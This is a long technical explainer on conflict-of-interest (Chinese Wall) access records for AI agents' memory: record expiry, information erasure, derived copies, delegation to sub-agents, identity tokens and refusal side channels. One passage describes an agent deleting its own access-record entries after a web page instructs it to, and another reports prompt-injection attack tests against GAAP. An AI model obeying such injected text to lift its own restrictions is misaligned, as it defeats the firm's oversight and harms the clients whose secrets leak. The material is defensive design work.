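DT is the complete record of what the system displayed for review and what the reviewer decided, and Beh is everything the main model did. If the review records of two runs match, the hidden content made no difference to the agent's behaviour. This property is a form of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference with an exception for reviewed material, much like Rushby's exception for a trusted reviewer. No filter on final answers can guarantee it, because the model has already read the content by the time it answers.

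An output filter is still worth keeping as a second check. If the system mislabels Monday's note as public, the check before loading will let the note through, but the filter may detect a sentence that the agent copies from it into Oil Company B's report.

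## When can an access record expire?

A note about Oil Company A restricts every session that loads it, no matter how old it is. Suppose the company buys the gas field in June and announces the purchase. In September, the note about its $2.4 billion limit is still in the agent's memory, and an analyst for Oil Company B asks whether the restriction must still apply.

An access record expires when the system stops using it to decide requests. The firm can still keep the old entries on file, and usually should.

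The restriction serves a purpose only while the agent can reach information from Oil Company A, the information is confidential, and the two oil companies compete. If any of these conditions fails, the restriction can safely end. The end of a session or the passing of time justifies expiry only if it guarantees that one of these conditions has failed.

### Five events that might end a restriction

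An access record can safely expire when a session ends only if nothing from that session can reach a later one. Monday's note can reach a later session, and so could a draft in a shared folder or a transcript that later sessions can search.

A time limit is safe if it outlasts either the memory or the secret. Amazon's 24-hour limit on policy events outlasts neither when notes last for months. Suppose the firm deletes each note after 30 days and each backup after 60. A record that lasts slightly over 90 days looks long enough. But on day 29 the agent can copy the limit into a new note, which lasts until day 59, and on day 58 it can copy that one. The number never disappears, although every note disappears on schedule. To prevent this, a derived item d has to take the earliest deletion date among its sources:

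expiry(d) = min{expiry(p) : p is a source of d}.

Under this rule, the last note containing the limit is deleted on day 30 and the last backup on day 90, so the record can expire on day 91.

Publication ends the need for secrecy only for the facts that become public. If Oil Company A announces that it paid $2.3 billion, its rivals still don't know that it would have paid up to $2.4 billion. Knowing this limit could help Oil Company B in the next auction. If an entry shows only that the agent read the board paper, the restriction can't lapse until everything the agent kept from the paper is public or useless to a rival. If items are labeled individually, a reviewer can release the announced price and keep the limit restricted. Staleness is harder to judge than publication because nobody announces it, and Oil Company A can judge better than the firm whether an old limit still reveals how it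 bids.

The conflict can also end. Suppose Oil Company A sells its wells and starts building solar farms. The firm removes the two oil companies from its list of competing pairs, and the agent may then open Oil Company B's files. But the board paper is still confidential, so its contents must stay out of Oil Company B's reports. Oil Company A also now competes with Solar Company, and the system can keep the agent out of Solar Company's files only if it still has the record of what the agent read. If Oil Company A merely stops being a client, the conflict continues and the restriction should too.

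If the firm erases the memory, it can lift the restriction even while the limit is still secret and the companies still compete. This is safe if the agent can't load any remaining copy, including summaries, and can't reopen the board paper.

### How lawyers and securities firms end restrictions

Human professions face the same question with people, whose memories can't be erased. Rule 1.9 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* bars a lawyer from acting against a former client in the same or a substantially related matter unless the client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing. Most US states base their own rules on the *Model Rules*. Rule 1.9 has no time limit, but under the official commentary, information that has become public ordinarily does not disqualify the lawyer, and the passage of time can matter because it makes information obsolete. The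 former client doesn't have to show what the lawyer remembers, because a court can infer from the kind of work involved what the lawyer probably learned.

A lawyer may use a former client's information against that client once it is "generally known". Under the Association's Formal Opinion 479 (2017), information in a court file does not qualify merely because anyone could look it up. An agent that can search every public record might easily mistake publicly available information for generally known information.

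Rule 1.10 deals with lawyers who change firms. The new firm can represent the opponent of a lawyer's old client if it notifies the old client in writing and screens the lawyer, who then takes no part in the matter and no share of the fee. The old firm can act against a client who left with the lawyer, even in a related matter, if nobody who stayed has material confidential information. The old firm's situation is the closest human counterpart to erasure, because the information leaves with the lawyer.

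Securities firms sometimes bring a research analyst "over the wall" to help with a confidential deal, then restrict the analyst's publishing and trading until the information is public or no longer matters to investors. Information can take time to become public after it is announced. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), a US appeals court held that a director who ordered shares just after a press announcement should have waited until the news could have reached investors over the main newswire. Under the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2014), anyone who gives investors inside information to test interest in a company's deal must tell them when it stops being inside information. The investors must also judge this for themselves.

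None of these releases relies on anyone forgetting. Publication works because everyone else now has the information, and screening works even if the lawyer remembers every word. Forgetting gives some help only to a fixed cooling-off period. A consultant who read a long board paper three years ago has probably forgotten the exact figure, but an agent's stored note still contains "$2.4 billion". A firm that adapts a human cooling-off period for its agent should therefore base the length only on how quickly the information goes stale.

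### What happens to information already released

When a restriction expires, the policy changes while the system is running. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2018) lists other causes of policy changes, including promotions, new staff roles and withdrawn privileges. Some of these loosen a policy and others tighten it.

*The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (Broberg, van Delft and Sands, 2015) defines a dynamic policy as a set of flow relations and a specification of how the system moves between them. Each flow relation states who may pass information to whom, and only one is in force at a time. A separate meta-policy controls which changes the system may make. The firm's expiry conditions belong in the meta-policy, for example as a rule that only a reviewer who has confirmed the end of a conflict may remove a pair of companies from the list.

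Researchers disagree about which information flows a changing policy should allow. Broberg and colleagues call each such choice a facet and illustrate it with two similar programs, one that looks safe and one that looks unsafe.

The facet most relevant to expiry is replaying, which means releasing information again after the policy has tightened. Suppose Oil Company A lets the firm share its drilling costs with the comparison team in March and withdraws permission in June. The agent could treat the March release in any of these ways:

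| How long the release counts | Example from Broberg and colleagues | May the agent send the same costs in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently | A file that the US military once received from the National Security Agency | Yes |
| While the recipient still has a copy | A credit card number in a log that nobody has cleared | Only if the team still has the March figures |
| Only while the policy permits it | An online magazine after a subscription ends | No |

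Broberg and colleagues don't recommend one answer for every system. The firm should choose one in its agreement with Oil Company A, because a client who withdraws permission probably expects the answer in the last row, while a programmer may well assume the one in the first.

The two-session leak is an example of another facet, time-transitive flow, in which information moves from one place to another through a third, although the policy never allowed the direct flow at any moment. In the paper's example, a hospital may see a patient's data during treatment. After the patient leaves, a new doctor joins and receives the hospital's copy. Each step was allowed when it happened. Monday's note carries Oil Company A's limit through the agent's memory in the same way. Swamy and colleagues designed a programming language, Rx, partly to prevent such flows, but Broberg and colleagues found that Rx's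 formal definition of security still accepts them. An expiry rule that checks only the current permissions would accept them too.

Under a facet called direct release, information counts as released once the policy permits the flow, even if nobody has read it. An access record, by contrast, normally lists only what the agent opened. If the agent could open files by routes that the record doesn't cover, the firm should assume that the agent has read everything it could reach.

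The remaining facet is conflicting permissions. Suppose both oil companies let the team publish the average of their two drilling costs, the team does so, and Oil Company A then withdraws. If the team publishes Oil Company B's cost next, anyone can calculate Oil Company A's. Every security definition the paper surveys accepts a flow if some part of the policy permits it, so all would allow this. The firm needs a stricter rule for published figures.

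### Observers who remember and observers who forget

Whether releasing information twice does harm depends partly on whether the recipient remembers the first release. Askarov and Chong (2012) account for this memory in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, where they define security to mean that an observer learns only what the current policy allows.

They represent an observer's knowledge as the set of starting values that fit what the observer remembers. A smaller set means more knowledge. Van Delft, Hunt and Sands (2015), in *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies*, restate the condition as

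k(t·v) ⊇ k(t) ∩ {σ′ : σ′ ≡ σ}.

Here t is what the program has shown the observer so far, v is the next output, and k gives the observer's knowledge. The true starting state is σ, and σ′ ≡ σ means the current policy doesn't let the observer distinguish σ′ from σ. After seeing v, the observer may therefore have ruled out only starting states that it had already ruled out or that the current policy lets it distinguish from σ.

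Suppose an observer knows that Oil Company A's limit is $2.2, $2.3 or $2.4 billion. A program displays the limit while the policy allows it. The policy then tightens, and the program displays the limit again.

| Moment | Possible limits for an observer who remembers everything | Possible limits for an observer who forgets the first display |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first display | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 |
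| Just before the second display | 2.4 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 |
| After the second display | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Verdict on the second display | Secure, because the observer learns nothing | Insecure, because the observer learns the limit |

Askarov and Chong show that a program can be secure against an observer with perfect recall but insecure against one with a weaker memory. This is possible because the security condition depends on what an observer learns, and an observer who remembers everything has less left to learn.

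Requiring security against every possible observer would rule out some safe programs, as Askarov and Chong showed. Suppose a program displays 0 or 1 while the policy allows it, and always displays 2 after the policy tightens. This is plainly safe. But suppose the first number is 0, and an observer would remember seeing a 1 but forgets seeing a 0. When the 2 arrives, this observer can't recall a 1, so it infers that the first number was 0 at a time when the policy forbids learning it. Van Delft and colleagues fixed this for a weaker form of security that ignores anything an observer could infer just by counting outputs. They assume that every observer has kept count, which makes it reasonable to require security against all observers.

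An agent could plausibly have such lopsided memories. If the firm tells its agent to save a note only when a bid exceeds $2 billion, an agent that knows the Monday session took place but finds no note from it can infer that the bid was $2 billion or less.

In *Dynamic Policies Revisited*, Ahmadian and Balliu would not accept the repeated display even for the observer who remembers. They think the mistake is the policy change, because no new policy can take back what the observer still knows. They call such a change inconsistent, and the designer can either reject it or repair it by adding the observer's existing knowledge to what the new policy permits. They prove that the expected order holds again once a system allows only consistent changes, so a program secure against an observer with perfect recall is also secure against one who forgets everything at each policy change.

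They use that forgetful observer to model cases such as an employee who leaves a company. The employee may have kept copies of documents, but the company's system should still refuse to provide them again. The model covers only what the system gives out after the employee leaves, not what the employee knows.

That isn't enough for the advisory firm, because it controls the agent's memory and has promised its clients more. If the firm clears Oil Company A from the access record while the note remains, the new session's policy will be based on the false assumption that the agent knows nothing about the company.

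In Eggert and van der Meyden's model, by contrast, defining security for an observer with perfect recall is equivalent to defining it for one who sees only the present state. The information an observer may have can only grow in this model, so a tighter policy cuts off new information but doesn't take back what the observer was already allowed to have. This suits a consultant well, but not a client who asks the firm to delete what its agent learned.

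### What counts as erasure?

In *Language-Based Information Erasure*, Chong and Myers (2005) proposed policies that require a system to erase information or make it less accessible. Under their simplest policy, written a ᶜ↗ b, information starts at security level a, and once condition c is true, only observers at level b or above may learn anything about it. Erasure therefore tightens a restriction, whereas declassification loosens one. Chong and Myers develop this contrast in *End-to-End Enforcement of Erasure and Declassification* (2008).

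Hunt and Sands (2008), in *Just Forget It*, turned the idea into a test that compares two runs. A program erases a variable x to level b if it meets this condition:

1. Take two starting states that differ only in the value of x.
2. Run the program from each.
3. The final states must look the same to every observer except those at level b or above.

Both of these small programs, adapted from the paper, overwrite a credit card number stored in `cc`:

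```
Program 1:   y := y + 1
             cc := 0

Program 2:   if isVisa(cc) then y := y + 1
             cc := 0
```

Program 1 erases the card number, but Program 2 doesn't, because y still reveals whether the card was a Visa. An agent does the same thing as Program 2 if it reads the board paper, writes "serious buyer" in a note because the limit is high, and then deletes the paper.

A shop's server has to use a customer's card number before erasing it, so Hunt and Sands also define erasure for a block of code. They write `input x : a↗b in C` to mean that the program reads x at level a, runs the block C, and afterwards lets nothing below level b depend on x. In their example, the server sets `cc`, which holds the card number, to zero after each sale but keeps `payment`, which was computed from it. The server does not meet the definition because the card number can still be recovered from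 `payment`.

For the firm, x is the board paper, C is Monday's session, and b can be an archive that only compliance staff may open. After the session, the agent's behavior must not depend on the paper, but the archive can keep a copy. The firm doesn't need the stricter policy of deleting every copy.

In *A Semantic Hierarchy for Erasure Policies*, Del Tedesco, Hunt and Sands contrast this logical erasure with physical erasure and let a policy set an upper limit on what the system may retain. The firm could permit its agent to retain only the fact that it once worked for Oil Company A. Agent memory has both of the practical problems that Askarov, Moore and colleagues identify in *Cryptographic Enforcement of Language-Based Information Erasure*: working out which data to erase, and reliably deleting large amounts of it from storage that the owner can't trust.

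### The copies an agent leaves behind

Deleting Monday's note removes one file. Depending on the memory system, the limit could survive in several other places:

| Copy | How the limit can survive | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The original note | Databases can leave deleted text in unused pages or a history table | Overwriting the storage, or destroying the key to encrypted text |
| Summaries and extracted facts | The model has restated the limit in new words | Following recorded sources to every derived item |
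| Search index | Index files can keep "deleted" embeddings, from which an attacker can recover much of the text | Rebuilding the index without the item |
| Plans and model caches | A running agent can still be using the limit | Returning to an earlier state and replaying the work without the note |
| Backups | Restoring one brings the note back | Deleting the backup, or destroying its key |
| A model trained on the note | The limit has influenced the model's weights | Going back to a model trained without it |

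In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) report that Mem0 has the first problem. When version 2.2.1 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

Their own system, LinEra, deletes encryption keys instead of searching for copies. It works as follows:

1. Each original message gets a key, which the system computes from a master secret.
2. Each derived item gets a key that the system computes from the keys of all its sources, plus a value of its own.
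3. To forget a message, the system alters the master secret so that it can no longer produce that message's key. Other messages' keys still work.
4. Without the message's key, the system can't compute the key of any item derived from it, directly or through other items.

The encrypted copies can stay in old backups, since nobody can read them. The system doesn't have to find them either.

This depends on having a complete list of sources. LinEra counts everything that was in context when the model wrote an item as a source, whether or not the item seems to use it. This is the same cautious approach as giving every note the label of its whole session. Ameur and colleagues also tried listing only the three sources that most resembled the new item, but this offers no guarantee, because a summary can include a detail from a source that the method missed.

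Researchers tested LinEra on ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing the memories. They planted secrets, asked the system to forget them, and then gave an attacker every stored file and all current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each item was encrypted under its own key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the derived items remained readable. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

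The system also forgets harmless items that the model wrote while a forgotten message was in its context. If an item has f sources and users delete a random fraction p of all messages, the item survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. When p is 1%, an item with four sources has a 96% chance of surviving, but one with 130 sources has only a 27% chance. In the experiment, forgetting 1% of messages removed 73.0% of derived items when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Lin and colleagues report that a standard accuracy score for the answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message extracts. Rewriting the lost items from the remaining messages restored answer quality, but required another model call for each affected session or extract.

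If each session served one client, the advisory firm's losses would be smaller than these averages. Erasing Oil Company A's files would then destroy notes about Oil Company A, most of which the firm wants gone anyway.

According to Ameur and colleagues, no storage system can erase what a model's weights already contain, information that another source repeats, or anything that someone copied out before the deletion. If an email to Bank A also mentions the $2.4 billion limit, erasing the board paper leaves the figure in the email. If the firm has fine-tuned a model on Oil Company A's files, that model should stay restricted until the firm replaces it.

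### What can a firm verify after deletion?

LinEra's proof assumes that the attacker never had the master secret from before the deletion. A backup containing the old secret would undo the erasure, so the firm has to keep the secret out of its ordinary backups. The firm also has to trust that the software recorded every source.

Most memory systems have no such proof, so their owners must test them. Lin and colleagues define verified forgetting as a limit on the chance that a test question still exposes the deleted information:

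Pr[Expose(q, M′) = 1] ≤ ε.

M′ is the memory after deletion, q is a question drawn at random from a chosen set, and ε is a limit the tester sets beforehand. The tester must also state which parts of the system the claim covers, and show that the questions could expose the information before it was deleted. Otherwise a system would pass even if its search tool had merely failed to find the information.

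If none of 300 independently drawn questions exposes anything, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true exposure rate is below about 1%. That bound applies only to questions like those in the set, and an analyst who knows the gas market may ask one that is more likely to expose something.

Lin and colleagues describe several tests from 2026 that check for deleted information in different places. MemCut runs an ordinary search, then gives a model the surviving items linked to the deleted one and checks whether it can recover the information. AfterDeleteBench compares an agent that saw a secret and deleted it with an agent that never saw it, and checks whether the secret returns in a later session. This comparison is close to Hunt and Sands's definition, which also compares runs that differ only in the secret. It would suit the firm too, because an agent that had truly lost the limit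 should make the same offers for the field as one that never read the board paper.

AUBench also counts information that an agent can look up again with its tools. Deleting the note achieves little if the agent can still open the board paper, so the firm must also withdraw that access.

Ordinary deletion has had discouraging results so far. Ameur and colleagues cite a benchmark in which current memory systems rarely completed a request to forget. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had learned harmful procedures and derived new ones from them. Removing the original procedures recovered little of the agent's lost performance, while removing every descendant recovered more, but not all of it.

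For a secret as valuable as a bid limit, the firm should not rely on test results alone to lift a restriction. If its storage offers no stronger guarantee, assigning the work to an agent that never read the board paper costs less than lifting the restriction by mistake.

### Why the record must outlast the memory

The firm should erase the memory first and end the restriction only after checking that the memory is gone. If it clears the access record first, any session that starts before the memory is erased can load it without a restriction. If the erasure then fails, nobody will know that the session needed a restriction.

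Even after a successful deletion, the firm should keep the old entry and mark it inactive. A client may ask which agents read its files and when they lost the information, and the firm can't answer from a memory it has wiped. The entry also identifies people who read the agent's work before the deletion and still remember it. EU market abuse rules similarly require a company to keep each list of people with inside information for at least five years after drawing it up or updating it, even if the information became public within days.

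The inactive entry should contain no client information. It should record the agent's identity, a reference number for the file instead of its title, the company, the time of access, and who confirmed the deletion and how. Lin and colleagues note that a record of which items came from which sources doesn't have to keep the deleted text. LinEra leaves its map of sources unencrypted, which reveals how many items came from a deleted file but not what they contained. The firm should let compliance staff read these entries but keep them out of the agent's searches.

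The entry is also useful for restoring backups. Suppose a disk fails in October and the firm restores a copy of the agent's memory from May, before it erased Monday's note. Lin and colleagues require a restored memory to respect every deletion made since the backup. If the system still has the old entry, it can remove the note again before any session starts, or reactivate the restriction if it can't remove the note.

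## Whose history counts when agents share memory or delegate work?

An entry in the access record must name who or what read the file. For Monday's board paper, the firm could name the analyst who asked for it, the agent's account, the running program, the language model, or the memory store that now holds the note. The choice matters little when one analyst works with one agent, but it becomes important once agents hand each other work or read each other's notes.

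Brewer and Nash chose the human user, so that nobody could reach both sides of the wall by switching programs. Agents make such switching routine, and every candidate has a weakness of its own:

| Whose record it is | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The analyst | Thursday's analyst had read nothing about Oil Company A, but the agent's memory held the note |
| The agent's account | A copy of the agent under a new account starts with an empty record |
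| The running program | Starting another program clears the history |
| The model | One model can serve every client, which merges their histories, and replacing it clears them all |
| The memory store | It misses what a session has read but not saved, and what people remember |

The firm therefore needs a record for each place where a client's information can remain: people, running sessions, memory stores, and any model it has trained on client files. When information passes from one holder to another, the receiver's record should become

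R(receiver) ∪ R(sender).

If that union contains two competitors, the system must refuse the transfer. This rule extends Sharifi's procedure for reads and writes to messages, copies and merged memories. Under Brewer and Nash's choice of subject, anything an analyst's agents read must also count as read by the analyst.

Brewer and Nash extend their model to check permissions separately from history. The extended model allows a request only if the user may run the program, the program may open the file, and the user's history allows the access. In the same way, the firm can limit what each agent's account may open without giving each account its own wall.

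### A sub-agent returns a summary

Suppose an analyst's agent starts a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the work and reports back.

1. The parent agent sends the task. The sub-agent inherits the parent's record, because the instructions could contain anything in the parent's context.
2. The sub-agent reads Oil Company A's board paper, and its record becomes {Oil Company A}.
3. It returns a summary. The parent never opened the board paper, but its record also becomes {Oil Company A}.
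4. The parent starts another sub-agent to read Oil Company B's drilling plan. This one inherits {Oil Company A}, so the system refuses the request.

If the parent starts both sub-agents at the same time, both inherit an empty record and both reads go through. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with a shopping task. An agent allowed to buy one item delegates to two others, each also allowed to buy one, and together they buy two. Their remedy is a shared record in which the limit is checked and part of it reserved in one indivisible step. For the firm, the shared record is the analyst's. The first read to arrive adds its company to that record, and the system refuses the other.

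Waiting until the summaries come back would be too late, because by then one analyst's programs have opened both companies' files. If a request times out, the firm should count the file as read until it knows that the file never arrived, just as Zhou and Zhang would keep a purchase reserved until the seller confirms what happened.

Permissions behave differently from histories. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a sub-agent's permitted scope is

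S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ),

which means that agent pᵢ may do only what both its parent and its own role allow. The scope can only shrink with each step down the chain, and so can budgets such as the number of irreversible actions. The chain also carries a record of earlier actions, which the surrounding infrastructure maintains. A history, by contrast, grows in both directions, because instructions go down the chain and results come back up.

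Limits on delegation don't remove that history. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes delegations that expire, those that may pass through only a fixed number of agents, and those that need several people's approval. When a delegation expires, the sub-agent loses its right to act, but its summary stays in the parent's context.

Checking each agent separately also misses what agents can do in combination. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) borrows an example from Android phones, in which an app that can read a password gives it to an app that can use the internet. The paper's defence, SEAgent, tracks information across agents and tools. It stopped every attack in the paper's benchmarks, but those attacks involved manipulated or untrusted agents, not honest agents working for competing clients.

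### An agent is copied with its memory

A copy should start with the original's full record, even if it has a new name, account and owner. The two records can then diverge. Suppose the firm copies an agent that has worked only for Bank A. One of the two can then serve Oil Company A and the other Oil Company B, which gives them the labels [1, 1] and [2, 1]. From then on, they must never exchange notes.

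A copy of an agent that has read Oil Company A's files can't serve Oil Company B. To serve B, the firm would have to copy a backup of the agent made before it first read those files.

The system must also compare the copied memory with the recipient's record. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes workspaces that a colleague can load to restore the saved memory in their own session. Access depends on whether the colleague is an owner, an editor or a viewer. Under a Chinese Wall, it would also have to depend on what the colleague has read.

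These workspaces keep task settings, generated code and version details, but deliberately leave out conversations and tool-call logs. This saves space and protects some private details, but it also leaves the workspace without evidence of which client files went into it. The firm would need to attach that access record separately, and the system should refuse to load any workspace that lacks one.

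### Two agents pool their notes

If one agent's record is [1, ⊥] and another's is [2, ⊥], the combined label is SYSHIGH, so neither agent may load the pooled notes. An agent at [1, ⊥] could pool with one at [⊥, 1], and both would then be at [1, 1]. If the second agent later tries to pool with one that serves Oil Company B, the system must use the second agent's new label, because the old one, [⊥, 1], would let Oil Company A's information through.

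The two oil agents can still keep their notes on the same server if the system checks each note before loading it. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent frameworks mostly choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a middle course with private and shared notes. Every note has an unchangeable record of when the system created it, for which user, with which agents and from which resources. When agent a serves user u at time t, it can use these notes:

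M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}.

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to note m, and R(m) is the set of resources they used. A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may call at the current time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may open at that time. If the firm withdraws an agent's access to the board paper, the agent also loses access to every note made from it, whereas ordinary revocation leaves those notes accessible.

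The rule still isn't a Chinese Wall, because it depends on what an agent may open, regardless of what it has already opened. If an agent may choose freely between the two oil companies, both companies' files are in R(a, t), so notes from both can enter the same context. The firm could fix this by removing a company's competitors from R(a, t) as soon as the agent opens that company's files or loads a note made from them. R(m) would also have to include the sources of any earlier notes that went into m. Each session would need its own R(a, t), or one analyst's work would restrict everyone who uses the agent.

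Filtering a shared memory can withhold a lot of useful information. In the medical episodes of *GateMem*, adding details of the requester and the access policy to an ordinary search reduced GPT-5.4's violations from 25% to 11%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate questions that the model answered properly from 65% to 37%. A filter that works from exact company labels might withhold less, but *GateMem* didn't test one.

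General lessons need a different route into the common notebook, since an agent can't reliably decide which ones are safe to share. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes, as a design hypothesis, that entries pass an approval step before they are added, with a person or a set procedure settling disputes. An approval step would suit the firm's sanitized notes, which need a reviewer anyway.

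### The model changes and the memory stays

If the firm replaces its model, the new model should inherit the record of any memory it can load, because Monday's note contains the same $2.4 billion limit whichever model reads it. The old model retains no history unless the firm trained it on client files.

A trained model has its own record, which the system must combine with the memory's. If the firm trained the new model on Oil Company B's files, the system must refuse to connect it to Oil Company A's notes.

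A new model may also handle the same memory differently. When *GateMem* gave models the complete history of its office episodes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro violated the access policy in 19% of tests and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 69%. A record attached to the memory applies no matter which model reads it.

### How identity travels between agents

These rules work only if a request arrives with a reliable account of who started it. Amazon's AgentCore does this with signed tokens, which AWS describes as follows:

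1. An analyst's request reaches the Gateway with a session ID. The Gateway creates a token containing that ID and the analyst's identity.
2. The token goes to the agent's runtime, the service that runs the agent's code.
3. When the agent calls a tool, the runtime exchanges the token for a new one. The new token keeps the session ID and the analyst's identity, and extends a list of the services that the request has passed through.
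4. The Gateway checks the tool call against the history of the analyst's session.

The agent's code never has to handle the token, and a signature prevents anyone along the way from changing the token. Each token lasts 15 minutes, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. A request can also pass through a second gateway, which applies its own policies to the same session, so the firm would have to attach its competitor rule to both.

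The chain works only within one AWS account and one Region, Amazon's term for a geographic group of data centres. If the firm's London office runs a sub-agent in another account, the token isn't passed along with the request. A program that calls the Gateway directly, without the AgentCore runtime, has to supply the session ID itself, and if it generates a new ID, it gets an empty history.

An outside supplier's agent is harder to handle because the token can identify the analyst who asked for a market report, but not the other oil companies whose files the agent has read. Sandhu's condition for new users fits this case, so the agent should enter with a label that covers what it has already seen. If the supplier can't provide that label, a reviewer should clear the report before the firm lets it into any session that holds an oil company's files.

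Tokens also identify callers but not the sources of the information those callers provide. Monday's note stays in memory long after the last of Monday's tokens expires.

### A disclosure history that outlasts the task

In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang identify GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) as a system that keeps its disclosure history across tasks. Stanley, Verma and colleagues designed it for personal assistants (*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, 2026).

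GAAP marks each private item, follows the marks through the agent's plan, and asks the user before an item goes to a new recipient. It saves the answer for next time. It also keeps a disclosure log of each item sent, who received it, when, and in which tool call.

The log matters when disclosed information comes back to the assistant. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant gives an airline its user's passport number while checking the user in for a flight. In a later task, the user asks the assistant to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in its log, marks the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number, and prompts the user before sending it.

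The log treats files the same way, so it would have recorded that Monday's note put information from the board paper into the file "gas_valuations". On Thursday the file would have come back with the board paper's mark, and GAAP would have checked for permission before the agent emailed an offer to Oil Company B.

The firm would need to have Monday's and Thursday's analysts share a log, whereas GAAP builds its permissions around a single user. It would also have to send the permission request to someone who can speak for Oil Company A, rather than to an analyst working for its rival.

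Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model:

| Measure | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on at least one task | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Cost of two public sets of tasks | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task on those sets | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

Two other defences, which relied on a model's judgement, each let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks. GAAP completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent on one public set and 10% fewer on the other, where tasks often take unexpected turns.

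Saving the user's answers reduced permission requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. The test used 20 tasks and 80 variations of them, so a firm with more varied work should expect more interruptions. None of the reported comparisons turns off only the disclosure log, so the results show that the whole design works but not how much the log contributes.

The log also doesn't record anything that happens outside GAAP. If an analyst uploads the board paper to a website by hand and the agent later downloads it, GAAP marks the download as coming from that website but doesn't connect it to Oil Company A. GAAP would still ask before sending the file on, but its question would be less informative.

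### Who should keep the record?

The component that grants access should write the entry in the same step. The record should be stored outside the agent's memory directory, where none of the agent's tools can change it. Analysts shouldn't be able to edit it either, since they may want to remove a restriction. If an entry is wrong, compliance staff can add a correction and leave the original in place. If the system can't reach the record, it should refuse the request.

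An agent that can edit its own record can remove its own restrictions. It might do this by mistake while tidying its notes, or because a web page tells it to delete every entry about Oil Company A. Stanley and colleagues design for the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes. In GAAP, the user must confirm even the names of private items. Otherwise the agent could store a Social Security number under the name "date of birth", and the system would check the wrong permission.

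Keeping the record elsewhere helps only if the software uses it. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service they had built. Its gateway replaces any agent identity the caller supplies with the verified one. But the code that fetched a memory by its ID checked only whether the memory belonged to the same customer. An agent without the necessary rights could therefore fetch another team's memory, even though the gateway had identified the agent correctly.

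The company fixed the fault the next day. In a new test, the service refused all 36 forbidden requests of this kind and granted all 48 permitted ones.

Search had a separate weakness. Even with a filter for the searcher's own team, 72 of 164 searches using a key that covered the whole customer account returned another team's secret. A different test found no leaks between teams in 80 searches, so the rate evidently depends on the set-up. This is a reason for the firm to test every route into its memory. *MAP-Graph* (2026) adds another check when an agent is about to act on a shared memory, which could stop the agent from using some of the memories that a faulty search wrongly returns.

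Margalit and colleagues had better results with provenance. They wrote 50 chains of four memories, with each memory listing the one before it as its source, and MemClaw reproduced every chain with the right authors. But the test program supplied those sources, so the result shows only that the service preserves the history it receives. If an agent left out the board paper, the chain would look just as complete.

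Moving a memory to another agent in MemClaw changes the stored agent ID, which the provenance test used to identify the author. A transfer could therefore make Oil Company A's note look like the work of Oil Company B's agent. To prevent this, the firm should keep the original author in a separate field.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose an analyst for Oil Company B asks an agent to open the company's drilling plan, and the system refuses because of a conflict of interest. If the firm has only two oil clients, the analyst now knows that the agent has worked for Oil Company A. With three oil clients, the refusal leaves two possibilities, and a request for another company's files would show which one is right. If the firm keeps its client list secret, the refusal also reveals that another oil client exists, and even that could be valuable while a gas field is for sale.

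Wording refusals vaguely helps a little to prevent leaks. The message should be the same for every kind of refusal, and fixed text is safer than an explanation written by the model. In one *GateMem* test, a patient's relative asked which of two medical charts a record belonged to. One system labelled its answer as redacted but still named the chart, which concerned a sexually transmitted infection.

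For stored notes, the system can respond as if the forbidden item didn't exist. MemClaw now does this by returning the standard "not found" code. Search results must leave the item out too, or the analyst will notice the difference. Hiding the item doesn't work for a file the analyst already knows about, such as Oil Company B's own drilling plan.

The agent's later behaviour can also reveal a refusal. If a blocked email makes the agent send a different one, an outsider can infer the block. GAAP lets the plan continue after a blocked call and returns an error that carries the same marks as the private data involved. Any later action that depends on the error then needs the same permissions as the data.

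Sandhu's fixed session labels avoid most of the problem. In a session labelled [2, ⊥], the system allows Oil Company B's files and refuses Oil Company A's, whatever the agent has done in other sessions. The refusals depend on the label the analyst chose and the analyst's own history, which the analyst already knows. But under Sharifi's more permissive rules, if User-B suddenly can't open Bank A's file, User-B can guess that someone has added a competitor's information to it.

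If the firm uses agents with permanent records, a dispatcher can choose a suitable agent before the analyst's request reaches one. The analyst then sees only that agent, not the ones the dispatcher passed over. The firm should keep a spare agent with an empty record, because a long wait for a suitable agent would also give the analyst information.
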